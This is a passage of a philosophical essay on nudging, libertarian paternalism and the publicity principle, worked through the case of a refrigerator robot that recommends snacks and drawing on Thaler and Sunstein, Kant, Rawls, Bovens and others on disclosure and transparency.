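# The publicity test for nudges and a home robot that steers snack choices

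## Nudges, libertarian paternalism and a robot that recommends snacks

A nudge is a feature of the setting for a choice that predictably changes what people do without removing any option or making one much harder or more expensive to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the word into public policy. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level. More people take the fruit, and anyone who wants cake can still have it. Congiu and Moscati (2022) call this the archetypal nudge in *A Review of Nudges*. Thaler and Sunstein justify this kind of steering by arguing that it leaves people free, serves their own good and could be defended in public.

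A robot could pursue the cafeteria's aim at home by saying "Have the fruit" when someone opens the refrigerator. *Relational Appliances* (Bickmore, Arjmand and Terzioglu, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind, a talking robotic head inside a refrigerator that recommends healthy snacks. As in the cafeteria, the person can still take the cake. But unlike a shelf, which is the same for everybody, the robot speaks to one person, can draw on stored information about that person, and can respond when the person takes the cake. Whether the defence of the cafeteria also covers the robot depends on which of these differences matter.

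### Carolyn's cafeteria

The cafeteria example comes from Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), in which a fictional character named Carolyn runs food services for a large city school system. Without changing any menu, Carolyn has some schools put carrot sticks at eye level and others French fries, and puts the desserts at the front of the line, at the end or in a separate line. In the story, this raises or lowers the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent. That figure is also invented, and Thaler and Sunstein dropped it from the final edition of *Nudge* (2021), where they wrote only of a noticeable effect.

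Carolyn is a choice architect, someone responsible for organising the setting in which other people decide. This setting, called the choice architecture, includes the order of the options, their placement and the words that describe them. Thaler and Sunstein also count as choice architects a doctor who describes treatments to a patient, a parent who describes educational options to a child, and a salesperson. A robot that talks about snacks does the same sort of work, and the people who decide what it will recommend are choice architects too.

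Carolyn cannot stay neutral, because the food has to go somewhere and its position affects what children eat. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, had already used a company cafeteria to make this point to economists who disliked paternalism of any kind. The cafeteria's director could arrange the food to make customers better off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein asked whether anyone would recommend either of the last two options.

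The argument that influence is inevitable carries over badly to the robot. Food in a refrigerator has to be arranged somehow, but nobody has to add a voice that recommends snacks. Thaler and Sunstein also defended an avoidable influence, however. In the same paper, they considered moving a cafeteria's desserts to another spot, so that diners would have to get up again after the meal to fetch one. No cafeteria has to do this, and it makes dessert more trouble to get. They accepted it because some diners would welcome the help against temptation, the desserts are not hard to find, and nobody forbids them. The robot needs a defence of this kind, and needs it more than an accidental arrangement of shelves does if Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, are right that people who deliberately try to change behaviour take on responsibilities by doing so.

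Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism, which means steering people towards what is good for them by their own standards while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They use "libertarian" to mean only that the steering preserves liberty. The position is paternalist because it tries to make people's lives longer, healthier and better, rather than simply giving them what they would have picked anyway.

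Their standard for "better" has changed. In 2003 they wanted it measured "as objectively as possible". By 2008 they defined a paternalistic policy as one that tries to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", a change that Hansen (2016) points out in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*. In 2021 they called this a paternalism of means and not of ends, since it helps people reach their own goals. The difference matters a lot for a snack robot. Under the 2003 wording, a nutritionist could largely settle whether fruit was the better snack. Under the later wording, the person choosing the snack judges which is better, although some philosophers doubt that people have settled preferences to consult.

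Snacks are a natural case for this approach. Thaler and Sunstein write that people choose well among ice cream flavours because they have experience of them and find out at once whether they like what they chose. Choosing between fruit and ice cream is harder because the effects on health come slowly and give poor feedback. They grant that eating is a pleasure in its own right and that an overweight person may be choosing rationally. They claim only that not everybody chooses the best possible diet, and that some people could benefit from a little help.

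### What counts as a nudge

The formal definition in *Nudge* is "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a predictable way", provided that it forbids nothing and leaves economic incentives much as they were. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Fruit at eye level qualifies, and a ban on junk food does not. Together with the aim that makes a nudge paternalistic, this gives four conditions:

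- **Open options:** everything the person could have chosen before is still there to choose.
- **Incentives:** prices, fines and rewards change little or not at all.
- **Avoidance:** going another way is easy and cheap.
- **Welfare:** the steering aims to make the person better off, as judged by themselves.

The welfare condition is part of libertarian paternalism, not part of the definition of a nudge. A shop that puts chocolate beside the till is nudging its customers, whether or not this is good for their health. Hansen and Jespersen report that Thaler signs copies of the book with the words "nudge for good", which would be unnecessary if every nudge were good. Thaler and Sunstein also ask choice architects to respect the publicity principle, which rules out policies they would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to the people affected.

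Small changes in placement work because people often go with an automatic answer without checking it. Thaler and Sunstein distinguish the fast, effortless Automatic System, which makes someone duck when a ball comes at them, from the slow, deliberate Reflective System, which handles sums like 411 times 37. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people's first answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Taking whatever is at eye level can be just as automatic. An "Econ", their name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks, would take the same lunch wherever it stood on the counter. Thaler and Sunstein's rule of thumb is therefore that a nudge changes what real humans do even though an Econ would ignore it.

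### Costs other than money

Read literally, the condition on incentives lets too much count as a nudge. Hansen and Jespersen observe that a 10,000-volt electric shock is not an economic incentive, so it would pass as a nudge under the main definition. To fix this, they follow the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whose 2010 article *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* defines nudges as ways of influencing choice without removing options or making the alternatives "appreciably more costly in terms of time, trouble, social sanctions, and so forth".

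Thaler and Sunstein had partly anticipated the problem. In a footnote in their 2008 book, they concede that hiding the candy raises the mental effort of choosing it, and say that a measure counts as a nudge only if any such burdens are small. Another footnote distinguishes a nudge from a "noodge", a Yiddish-derived word for a pest or persistent nag. In a cafeteria the wider list of burdens hardly matters, because a food display cannot nag anyone or look disappointed. A robot can nag without any special effort from its designers, by repeating itself every time the door opens, and they could easily give it a face and a tone of voice that express disappointment.

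### Advice, persuasion and nudging

Hausman and Welch also argued that plain advice is not paternalistic, because offering people facts and valid arguments does not reduce their control over their own evaluation and deliberation. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, reproduces the passage in which they compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary retirement plan and lets staff decide whether to join. The other, knowing that people tend to leave things as they are, designs a plan that will raise their future contributions. Both may leave staff better off. The voluntary plan mainly gives people a new option to consider. A default, which enrols people unless they object, can "push" them without appealing to reasons, and so takes away some of their control. Hausman and Welch think this makes a default look paternalistic, even when opting out is easy.

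*Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) draws the boundary elsewhere, counting reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges because they steer people and still let them go their own way. On this view, a robot that reads out the sugar content of a yoghurt is nudging. Hansen objects that if simply giving information is a nudge, it is hard to say what was new about nudging, and proposes restricting the term to influences that make use of people's biases, habits and limits of attention. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) deals with the same problem by calling every non-coercive influence, from flattery to rational argument, "steering", and keeping "nudging" for changes to the circumstances of choice.

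This dispute is partly about the word "nudge", but it also matters in practice because some influences need more justification than others. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, accept Sunstein's broad usage and sort nudges by how they work. Some give information, such as a sign about a dangerous river. Some block a mental shortcut, such as a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase. Others trigger a shortcut, and nearly all the ethical controversy concerns these, since few people object to information as such. Whether the robot's recommendation counts as a nudge therefore matters less than whether it gives the person a reason or influences the choice before they have considered one.

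No speaker relies on reasons alone, and Hausman and Welch admit that rational persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an aura of authority. They still see a large difference in aim between someone who offers an argument and happens to smile and someone who sets out to exploit inattention. A robot smiles only because its designers chose its face, voice and script, so their intentions are often easier to establish than a friend's. In the refrigerator experiment, the designers said their goal was "not to argue or educate" but to give a socially grounded nudge within a few seconds.

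### "Have the fruit", condition by condition

Suppose that the robot says only "Have the fruit", once, as the refrigerator opens.

The robot keeps the user's options open as long as it only talks. A refrigerator that locked the dessert drawer until evening would not keep them open, even if it explained why. The robot also leaves incentives unchanged, though it would change them if it gave shopping discounts for every apple.

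The robot's suggestion also looks easy to avoid, because ignoring three words takes no time. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff borrow a useful test from the philosopher Yashar Saghai, under which an influence leaves people in control if they could easily avoid doing what it encourages when they do not want to do it. Most adults who want cake can hear "Have the fruit" and take the cake. Speech is a little harder to ignore than a shelf, since people can look away from a bowl of apples but cannot choose not to hear a sentence. That seems a small burden the first time, but by the tenth visit of the evening the robot may be nagging.

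Whether the recommendation meets the welfare condition depends on more than its wording. A person who bought the robot to snack less has already shown what they count as better, and Thaler and Sunstein note that many overeaters are willing to pay other people to help them. If a juice company paid for the recommendation and the person's own goals played no part in it, the same three words would fail the welfare condition while satisfying the others.

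So the robot passes the publicity test in favourable circumstances. But in practice it rarely recommends a snack in a single sentence with nothing around it, and the context can change what kind of influence the recommendation is.

The robot might tell the person that the yoghurt has twice as much sugar as the fruit, and remind them that they asked for help eating less sugar. This is advice, and the person can check the claim, weigh it and decide that the sugar doesn't matter tonight. Hausman and Welch would not consider it paternalistic, and Sunstein would call it a nudge of the least objectionable kind.

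The robot might instead give no reason, mention the fruit first and turn its face towards the bowl just before the person reaches for a snack. Like placing fruit at eye level, this works by directing attention and saving effort, and someone who had already thought about the choice would probably ignore it. Everyone in the dispute over definitions would call it a nudge.

Suppose the person takes the cake, and the robot's voice drops or it remarks that this is the third time this week. The same snacks are available and no money is involved, so the recommendation is still a nudge if only economic incentives count. On Hausman and Welch's definition, it may no longer be one, because taking the cake now brings a social penalty. It may also fail the original condition that a nudge be "cheap" to avoid, if "cheap" covers embarrassment as well as effort.

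When a robot sounds disappointed, the discomfort some people feel is a penalty for choosing the cake, even though a machine cannot gossip or end a friendship. People who feel nothing face no such penalty. Designers cannot entirely remove this discomfort by writing kinder lines. Bickmore and colleagues gave their robot neutral responses to refusal, and some participants still felt watched or mildly guilty, while others were untroubled.

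No definition gives a threshold for "appreciable" discomfort. Hansen raises the same difficulty about money, asking what objectively separates a 5-cent charge on plastic bags, which Sunstein accepts as a nudge, from a 5-dollar one. A twinge that is gone by the time the person sits down again is a burden similar to the extra walk to the dessert table, but the burden is greater for someone who puts off opening the refrigerator to avoid a remark.

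### Tailoring and attachment

Two features of a home robot make the case harder than these examples suggest, and neither has a counterpart in Carolyn's cafeteria.

One difference is that a robot can tailor its nudges to one person, whereas Carolyn must pick an arrangement for everyone who passes along the line, and some of them will have good reason to want something else. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff treat this as a general weakness of nudges, because in any large group a nudge will push at least a few people against their own preferences. Sunstein has suggested personalised nudges as a remedy, though they involve some loss of privacy. A robot in one household could use its records to personalise its nudges thoroughly, and recommend grapes to a person who likes them and wants to eat more of them. But it could also use those records to choose the hour, tone and phrase that this person finds hardest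 to refuse.

People can also become attached to a robot in a way they don't to a shelf. After chatting with it in the kitchen every evening for a year, someone may see the robot as company and worry about letting it down. They may then take the fruit because the robot asked, without thinking much about the fruit, and may find it harder to refuse than in the first week, even if the robot uses the same words.

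## The publicity principle and what it permits

A robot can leave every snack within easy reach and still influence its owner in ways its makers would rather not explain. Thaler and Sunstein's safeguard against this is the publicity principle. They took the name from the American philosopher John Rawls, who traced the idea to Immanuel Kant. Kant's, Rawls's, and Thaler and Sunstein's versions differ, and the differences matter more when the influence comes from a company's robot than from a government.

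### Kant and Rawls

Kant proposed a publicity test in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In the translation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant thought that when a plan works only if it stays secret, the usual reason is that the people it threatens would resist it. For example, a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour cannot announce the plan, because other small states would unite against it or rival powers would fight over the territory. Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign that the plan was unjust.

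A plan that fails the publicity test is wrong, but passing doesn't show that a plan is right, because people with enough power have no need to hide what they are doing. Kant's example is a ruler so strong that nobody can resist, who can openly promise to execute the leader of any rebellion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that the stronger a despot is, the more of the despot's plans will pass.

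The result also depends on how someone words the plan. If the police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, the raid will fail, but that hardly makes it unjust. The same plan would still work if the police published it as a general policy of raiding criminals without warning. Kant gave no rule for choosing between the two descriptions. The makers of a snack robot would have the same choice. They could print "We help people snack better" on the box, but probably not "We lower the robot's voice at ten in the evening, when this owner is too tired to argue", even if both sentences describe the same product.

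It is also not obvious why a plan's failure under publicity should count against it morally. The philosopher David Luban suggested that it does only when the reaction that defeats the plan has a decent justification. It would be evidence against the method if owners switched the robot off because they resented a company taking advantage of their tiredness, but not much evidence if they did so because the explanation was long and boring.

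Some philosophers have rejected the publicity principle altogether. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to advocate openly, if the good results depend on the secrecy. Anyone who cared only about how much sugar people eat would have the same reason to keep a robot's methods secret. So a defender of publicity needs a reason for openness other than better results.

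Rawls used publicity for a different purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Publicity is one of five formal conditions on the principles they may consider. They have to assume that everyone will know the principles as well as if all had agreed to them, and will know that the others know them too. They then ask whether a society run on those terms would be stable and go well. Rawls was writing about the foundations of a society's institutions, not about small decisions such as where a school puts its carrots.

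### Thaler and Sunstein's version

Thaler and Sunstein kept Rawls's name for the principle but changed most of its content. In its simplest form, their version bans any policy that a government would "not be able or willing to defend publicly to its own citizens". It applies to single policies, whereas Rawls's condition applies to principles of justice. It is also less demanding. Rawls's citizens actually know the principles they live under, but a government can satisfy Thaler and Sunstein's version without disclosing anything, as long as it is ready to. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, call this hypothetical disclosure. Its form is closer to Kant's test than to Rawls's, since it judges each plan separately by how the plan would fare if it became public.

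Thaler and Sunstein give two grounds for the principle. The first is practical. A government with an indefensible policy faces embarrassment, "and perhaps much worse", if the policy comes to light. They suggest that those responsible for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib might have benefited from applying the principle. The second ground, which they call more important, is respect. A government that adopts policies it could not defend treats its citizens as tools for its own manipulation. They compare this to lying, because a liar also treats people as means and not as ends.

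In a home, the fear of embarrassment and respect for people no longer give a company equal reason to follow the publicity principle. Hundreds of pupils, teachers and parents pass through a school cafeteria every day, and one of them may well ask why the cake has moved. When a robot makes a remark to one person beside a refrigerator, nobody else hears it, and the company that scripted it may reasonably expect never to answer for it. The fear of embarrassment then gives the company little reason to behave well. Respect gives it as much reason as before, because using someone as a tool is no more acceptable in private. Thaler and Sunstein also disagree here with Sidgwick, whose argument would apply very well to a kitchen.

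Their other remarks on openness go a little further than the principle itself. They write that a government that makes organ donation the default should not be secretive about what it is doing. In 2008 they wrote that officials who choose the wording of signs and forms in order to steer people "should be happy to reveal both their methods and their motives". The final edition of *Nudge* (2021) keeps this phrase, and De Marco and Douglas quote it as a statement about official nudging in general. The phrase is useful because it separates what the influencer does from why, and many companies would willingly discuss only one of the two.

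### The test in steps

Applied to a particular influence, the principle comes to a short procedure:

1. State the method: what the robot does, and why this is likely to change what the person takes.
2. State the motive, including who gains if the method works.
3. Name the audience, meaning the people to whom the influencer owes this explanation.
4. Ask whether the influencer could defend the method and the motive to that audience.
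5. Ask whether the influencer would in fact be willing to.

Suppose the robot always names the fruit before the yoghurt, because its designers expect people to favour whatever they hear first. The owner has asked for help eating less sugar. The designers could explain this to the owner in two sentences, and they seem to have no reason to mind doing so.

Suppose a juice company pays for its product to come first. The method has not changed. The designers could still offer some defence, perhaps that the fee keeps the robot's price down, but an owner who bought the robot to eat better has good reason to reject it. If the designers keep quiet about the fee because they expect that reaction, they fail the last step as well.

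The test needs both of its last two steps. A company might have a good defence but keep silent to protect a trade secret from competitors. Another might shamelessly announce that it makes more money when people snack more, but have no defence to offer. The phrase "able or willing" is loose, and De Marco and Douglas paraphrase it as "able and/or willing". If willingness alone were enough, a shameless company could pass without a defence, so the sensible reading requires both.

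The wording problem from Kant arises again at the first step. A description of the method is specific enough only if it includes whatever makes the method effective. If the robot succeeds because it speaks when the owner is tired, then "it makes suggestions in the evening" omits the use of tiredness, which is the part that needs defending.

### Subliminal advertising, announced in advance

Thaler and Sunstein test their principle on a hard case, subliminal advertising, in which messages flash past too quickly for viewers to notice them. Using it secretly breaks the principle, and people are outraged when they learn of it. But a cinema could post a notice at the door saying that tonight's film contains hidden messages encouraging people to buy popcorn. The cinema would then have revealed its method and its motive, and anyone who objected could leave.

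Thaler and Sunstein still tend to think that this would not be acceptable. In a passage that Hansen and Jespersen quote, they object to this kind of manipulation because it is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". A viewer who has read the notice knows that messages are coming but cannot detect one when it appears or allow for its influence. The viewer also cannot check whether the messages are about popcorn or a candidate for mayor.

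Ivanković and Engelen (2019) report in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* that the philosopher Luc Bovens reached a similar verdict. He held that openly admitting to subliminal messaging does not make it any more permissible, because people also need to be able to recognise each instance of interference.

A robot could do something comparable with its voice. Its manufacturer might disclose in the manual that the robot speaks slightly more slowly when it names the fruit, by an amount too small to hear. An owner who had read the manual would know about the technique but couldn't tell whether the robot was using it on a given evening. The disclosure would help the owner decide whether to buy the robot, but it would help much less when the owner was choosing a snack.

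A defender of the principle could reply that the cinema never passed the test, because the principle requires a defence and the cinema has offered only an announcement. This seems right as a reading of the words. But someone still has to explain why no defence of the hidden messages would succeed, and Thaler and Sunstein's explanation is that the messages are invisible. The principle doesn't mention visibility. It requires influencers to be ready to defend their methods to the people they influence, and the standards for judging that defence have to come from somewhere else.

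### Too weak and too strong

Hansen and Jespersen conclude that Thaler and Sunstein have ended up with two standards. One requires policymakers to be ready to defend a policy, and the other, which is stronger, requires that people be able to see the policy working. Hansen and Jespersen argue that neither standard is an adequate guide.

They object that readiness is "awfully compatible with straightforward paternalism". A health minister who sincerely believed in banning desserts could defend the ban at a press conference, and a manufacturer could advertise a refrigerator that locks itself at eight o'clock, since neither has anything to hide. This is a correct objection to using the principle on its own, and Kant had conceded much the same about his own formula.

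Thaler and Sunstein can answer that they never meant the publicity principle to work alone. The dessert ban and the locked refrigerator both fail the condition that people's options stay open, so libertarian paternalism rules them out whatever the minister says in public. Hansen and Jespersen's argument weakens this answer. Supporters of nudging recommend it where people fail to act on their considered preferences, so they cannot assume that the same people will reliably notice an unwelcome nudge and resist it. Someone who reaches for cake out of habit at eleven at night may also follow a well-timed cue out of habit, in which case the open options give that person little protection. The argument is strong against cues that work without people noticing them, but much weaker against a plain suggestion such as "Have the fruit".

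The demand for visibility has the opposite fault. Hansen and Jespersen list familiar nudges that it would forbid:

- smaller plates in a cafeteria, meant to reduce how much people eat
- tall, narrow glasses, meant to reduce how much alcohol people pour
- stripes painted on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago before a dangerous curve, which give drivers the sensation of speeding up
- a doctor's choice of words in describing the risks of a treatment
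- possibly a default that registers people as organ donors, since few of them have thought about what a default does

The Chicago stripes are one of Thaler and Sunstein's own favourite examples. Sunstein has replied to critics in general terms that nudges are usually transparent and not covert, and in one sense the plates and stripes are in plain sight. But a diner cannot easily see that the plate affects the size of the helping, or that somebody chose it for that reason. If "visible" means only that the object can be seen, almost everything except subliminal messages passes, but if it means that people can see the influence at work, Hansen and Jespersen's list stands.

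They add that the demand creates what they call an ethical paradox. A choice architect has to arrange the setting somehow and knows that even details nobody notices will affect what people do. An architect who ignores those details neglects the people they affect, but one who uses them for people's benefit influences those people without their noticing. If both are wrong, the architect cannot act rightly.

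A snack robot doesn't need a voice, but one that speaks still faces the paradox, because it must use some pitch and speed and mention one snack before another. Once the designer learns that a warmer tone sells more fruit, they must choose the tone with that knowledge. Hansen and Jespersen do not consider a partial solution, which is to tell the owner about the effect and offer a choice of voices. This is easy for a robot, which can ask the one person it is talking to, whereas a city cannot ask every driver about the stripes on a road. The designer still has to choose the initial settings, so the paradox remains, but less of the influence is hidden and the designer has less excuse for what stays hidden.

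Hansen and Jespersen keep the demand for visibility but no longer treat it as a rule that every nudge must satisfy. They use it to sort nudges by whether the person affected could reasonably be expected to work out what the nudge is for and how it works. They also give examples of nudges that work well in full view, such as the words "look right" painted on London streets. On this approach, an invisible nudge is not automatically forbidden, but whoever uses it has to give more justification.

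### Telling people

Hausman and Welch would close part of the gap by requiring a government to actually inform people of its efforts to shape their choices, not merely be able and willing to. This requirement, which De Marco and Douglas quote in full, holds "even if doing so undercuts their effectiveness". Hausman and Welch want it both to protect people against abuse and to respect their autonomy. Sunstein later moved in the same direction, writing in 2015 that nudges should be "visible, scrutinized, and monitored" and, where feasible, open to public scrutiny in advance. He had in mind the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before adopting it.

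Disclosing a technique is better than merely being willing to disclose it, because disclosure does not depend on anyone asking. A robot's owner is unlikely to ask about a technique they have never suspected, so a manufacturer could be willing to explain it for years without ever having to do so.

The obvious objection is that telling people about a nudge will spoil its effect. Bovens wrote that these techniques work best when people are unaware of them. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gave the example of frightening pictures on cigarette packets, which may no longer shock a smoker who understands how they are meant to work. Experiments on disclosed nudges help show how often this happens, but the moral question is whether it would matter. Ivanković and Engelen think it mostly would not. They argue that if a nudge stops working once people know about it, this is probably because people see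 that it runs against their own reasons and goals, in which case it is good that it stops working. If it still works, either people accept its goal or they cannot easily resist it, and they think only the second case is worrying.

This reply works well for the juice company but less well for Grüne-Yanoff's smoker. A person who badly wants to quit might regret that the pictures have stopped working, since their goals haven't changed. Similarly, an owner who wants to eat less sugar might learn why the robot names the fruit first and find that the trick no longer helps. Disclosure has then taken away something the owner valued, a loss Hausman and Welch accept. For a robot with one owner, the loss is often avoidable, because the owner can hear the explanation once, during setup, and agree to the method without a reminder every time the door opens. How much that agreement is worth depends on whether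 the owner can later notice what the robot is doing and change their mind.

Other critics, Ivanković and Engelen report, hold that manipulation can be wrong even when it is transparent, so disclosing it does not make it acceptable. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson doubted that publicity and transparency together would remove a government's motive and opportunity to manipulate. Both points seem fair and limit what disclosure can achieve, but neither is a reason to prefer concealment.

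A more practical weakness is that very little disclosure can satisfy the demand. De Marco and Douglas note that Hausman and Welch seem to require only fairly general information. A leaflet stating that "this product uses insights from behavioural science to support healthy choices" might be enough, and it would tell the owner almost nothing about the robot's voice in the kitchen. De Marco and Douglas also observe that disclosure to other people does little to make the person being nudged aware of the nudge. A company could file a complete account of its methods with a regulator without telling its customers anything.

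### Who is the public in a kitchen?

Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the publicity principle is a good guideline "in both the public and private sectors". But they define it in terms of a government and its own citizens, and they do not say who takes the citizens' place when a company does the nudging.

Citizens can vote a government out, and in many countries they have a legal right to see official documents. Reporters and opposition politicians also have their own reasons to ask awkward questions. Far fewer of these checks apply to a company that sells robots. Systemic Justice's *Why Rely on the Nudged to Nudge the Nudgers* (2015) quotes a New York Times article in which Thaler wrote that, as far as he knew, government nudging teams in Britain and the United States had followed his guidelines scrupulously, but that he saw "much more troubling behavior" in the private sector.

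Thaler also discussed the argument that government is the greater danger because it has a monopoly on coercion, while customers can take their business elsewhere. He warned against lazily presuming that markets are good and regulation is bad. A snack robot shows one reason for caution, since people can only leave a company over an influence they have noticed. An owner who has grown attached to the robot may also find it harder to replace than a newspaper.

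The company could defend its methods to at least three audiences, one of which is the general public. Publishing the methods and defending them to journalists and regulators would probably discourage the worst abuses, but people may approve in the abstract of a robot they would not want in their own homes. Personalisation makes a public defence harder still, because when each owner hears different messages, the public has no common set to judge.

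Another candidate is the customer who paid for the robot, which is the answer a company would most naturally give. It works when the buyer lives alone. In a family, a parent may buy the robot to steer a teenager. A defence that satisfies the parent ("it gets him to eat fruit") may not satisfy the teenager, and guests have not agreed to anything.

The remaining candidate for the audience is the person the robot is talking to, and the argument from respect favours this one. If the wrong lies in treating a person as a tool, the company owes that person the explanation, and someone else's approval cannot replace it. The company can still explain itself to regulators as a check on abuse, but a remark made to the teenager passes the test only if the company could tell the teenager why the robot made it. Young children complicate this, since an explanation that a child could follow may not be much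 of a safeguard, so a parent has to judge on the child's behalf.

AI developers have written comparable rules for their models, which could matter here because such a model may compose what a robot says. Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI, in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, barred its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and gave psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as examples.

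Anthropic's rule, like Kant's, can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Discomfort about disclosing an influence is a warning, but feeling comfortable doesn't prove that the influence is acceptable. The rule also applies to individual remarks, which suits a robot whose sentences no committee will review. But a model can only be open about what it knows. If a juice company pays the manufacturer to have the robot recommend its juice, and the manufacturer doesn't tell the model about the fee, the model could follow both rules in every sentence and the owner still wouldn't know who was paying for the advice.

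## What the person being nudged must be able to see

People may not know when a sponsor has paid for a robot's recommendation. They may also not notice that the robot turned its head towards the juice, or not know that this could affect what they pick up. De Marco and Douglas divide what there is to know about a nudge into three classes, using the example of a cafeteria that puts its healthy food at eye level.

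Environmental facts describe the setting, for example that the healthy food is at eye level. Effect facts describe how the setting affects people, for example that food at eye level can influence what they consider and choose. Nudger facts describe who arranged the setting and why, for example that somebody who knew about the effect put the food there to get diners to take it.

Anyone standing in line can see where the food is. Knowing how its position affects people's choices takes some knowledge of psychology, which De Marco and Douglas doubt that most people have. Facts about the nudger are even harder to discern. Even a diner who understands the effect of placing food at eye level can't easily tell whether somebody chose to put the carrots there or they just ended up there.

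All three classes include both general facts, such as that shops put things where they want people to look, and particular ones, such as that this cafeteria moved its carrots up a shelf last week to get more people to eat them. Writers who agree that nudges should be transparent often disagree about which kind people need.

### One sentence about yogurt

Suppose that the robot says "Have the yogurt" as the refrigerator opens, and looks at the yogurt while saying it.

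| Class of fact | What there is to know | What the eater can tell unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The robot named the yogurt, spoke before the eater had chosen anything, and looked at the pot. | The words, certainly. The look and the timing are there to notice, but a hungry person may not notice them. |
| Effect | A confident suggestion, an early one and a look at the pot may each make the yogurt a likelier choice. | That suggestions influence people, yes. How much the look or the timing adds, probably not. |
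| Nudger | Somebody picked the yogurt, wrote the line and programmed the look, for some reason and perhaps for somebody's profit. | That the robot is there to get people to take the yogurt, yes. Who decided this, why, and why in these words, no. |

The prototype that Bickmore and colleagues built had a more elaborate line, which warned that the yogurt would soon run out and told the person to grab one first. The designers wrote it to use scarcity, a standard persuasive technique that relies on people's fear of missing out. Somebody at the refrigerator could hear the warning and count the pots, but could not tell from the sentence that the designers had matched a different technique to each snack, or that an unseen research assistant was watching through cameras and triggering every line.

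People can easily overlook how a shelf is arranged, but they will usually notice that a robot is recommending something. They usually can't see, however, why its designers chose the words it uses.

### Disclosure and awareness

When people ask for a nudge to be transparent, they may mean any of four things, according to De Marco and Douglas:

- The influencer would reveal the relevant facts if asked (hypothetical disclosure). The publicity principle requires this much.
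- The influencer does reveal them (actual disclosure).
- The person influenced could easily notice them (hypothetical awareness).
- The person influenced does notice them (actual awareness).

A nudge can be transparent in one of these ways and not in the others. If a manufacturer explains the scarcity line on page 40 of a manual nobody opens, it has disclosed the technique without making anyone aware of it. A dinner guest who works in advertising may recognise the technique at once, even if the manufacturer would deny using it. In De Marco and Douglas's extreme case, Cass Sunstein walks into the cafeteria and needs no notice to work out why the fruit is at eye level.

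People often fail to notice a nudge even when it is disclosed to them. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers told people about a nudge. In one pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed unprompted that the researchers had preselected an option. When a message pointed this out, the share rose only to almost 60 percent. Michaelsen therefore recommends calling such nudges "disclosed" rather than "transparent" unless somebody has checked that people understood. The same caution should apply when a robot's maker relies on a notice in the app.

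### Types, tokens and working in the dark

A cinema that posts a notice about its hidden popcorn messages is open about the kind of influence it uses. Bovens (2008) calls this type transparency in *The Ethics of Nudge*. The audience still lacks token transparency, which would let people recognise each instance.

Thaler and Sunstein accept a rearranged cafeteria but reject subliminal messages. Type transparency, or openness about the general method, cannot explain the difference, because an institution can announce either method. Bovens instead looks at whether people can detect each individual nudge (token transparency). A diner can see how the food is arranged on the counter when choosing.

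It is harder to decide how much token transparency to require. Bovens imagines a billboard beside the food line explaining that people tend to take what they reach first, that many customers want to lose weight, and that the healthier snacks therefore come first. But he writes that these techniques "work best in the dark". He illustrates why with car buyers, who will add an expensive radio to a new car on the day they buy it but would never pay as much for the same radio a day later. Once somebody points this out, they try to be more consistent. A diner who learns that they took the carrots because the carrots came first may likewise question whether that was a good reason to take them.

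Bovens requires only transparency in principle. The government doesn't have to announce each nudge, but a watchful person must be able to identify the intention behind it and raise the alarm if the government exceeds its mandate. This requirement is meant to protect the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them.

In most of the experiments that Michaelsen reviewed, disclosing a nudge did not change its effect, contrary to Bovens's claim that nudges work best in the dark. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because many participants missed or misunderstood the disclosure. Hansen and Jespersen also object that Bovens generalises from the wrong cases. Some nudges, such as calorie counts on a menu, work only if people notice them.

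It is also unclear whether the cafeteria passes Bovens's own test. He says it does, because anyone can see how the food is arranged. Hansen and Jespersen list a rearranged cafeteria among the nudges that people cannot see through, and Ivanković and Engelen agree. Each side is partly right. The position of the food is an environmental fact in plain view, but Bovens also wants a watchful person to identify the intention behind it, which is a nudger fact that most diners would have to guess.

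In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) still treats transparency in this sense as a safeguard for people who object to a government's nudges, but adds that people can license others to nudge them. Someone who lets a spouse plan healthier meals, knowing the spouse will use a few tricks, is still deciding for themselves. An owner who sets up a robot to help them eat less sugar gives it much the same licence. But the licence covers types of influence, and the owner can tell whether the robot has kept within it only if they can recognise individual instances.

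### Watchfulness

Bovens did not say how watchful a watchful person has to be. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt proposed that such a person could detect a nudge and understand its purpose "with not unreasonable effort and understanding". Ivanković and Engelen develop this idea by defining watchfulness as people's capacity, strengthened by the resources available to them, to detect nudges that undermine their aims.

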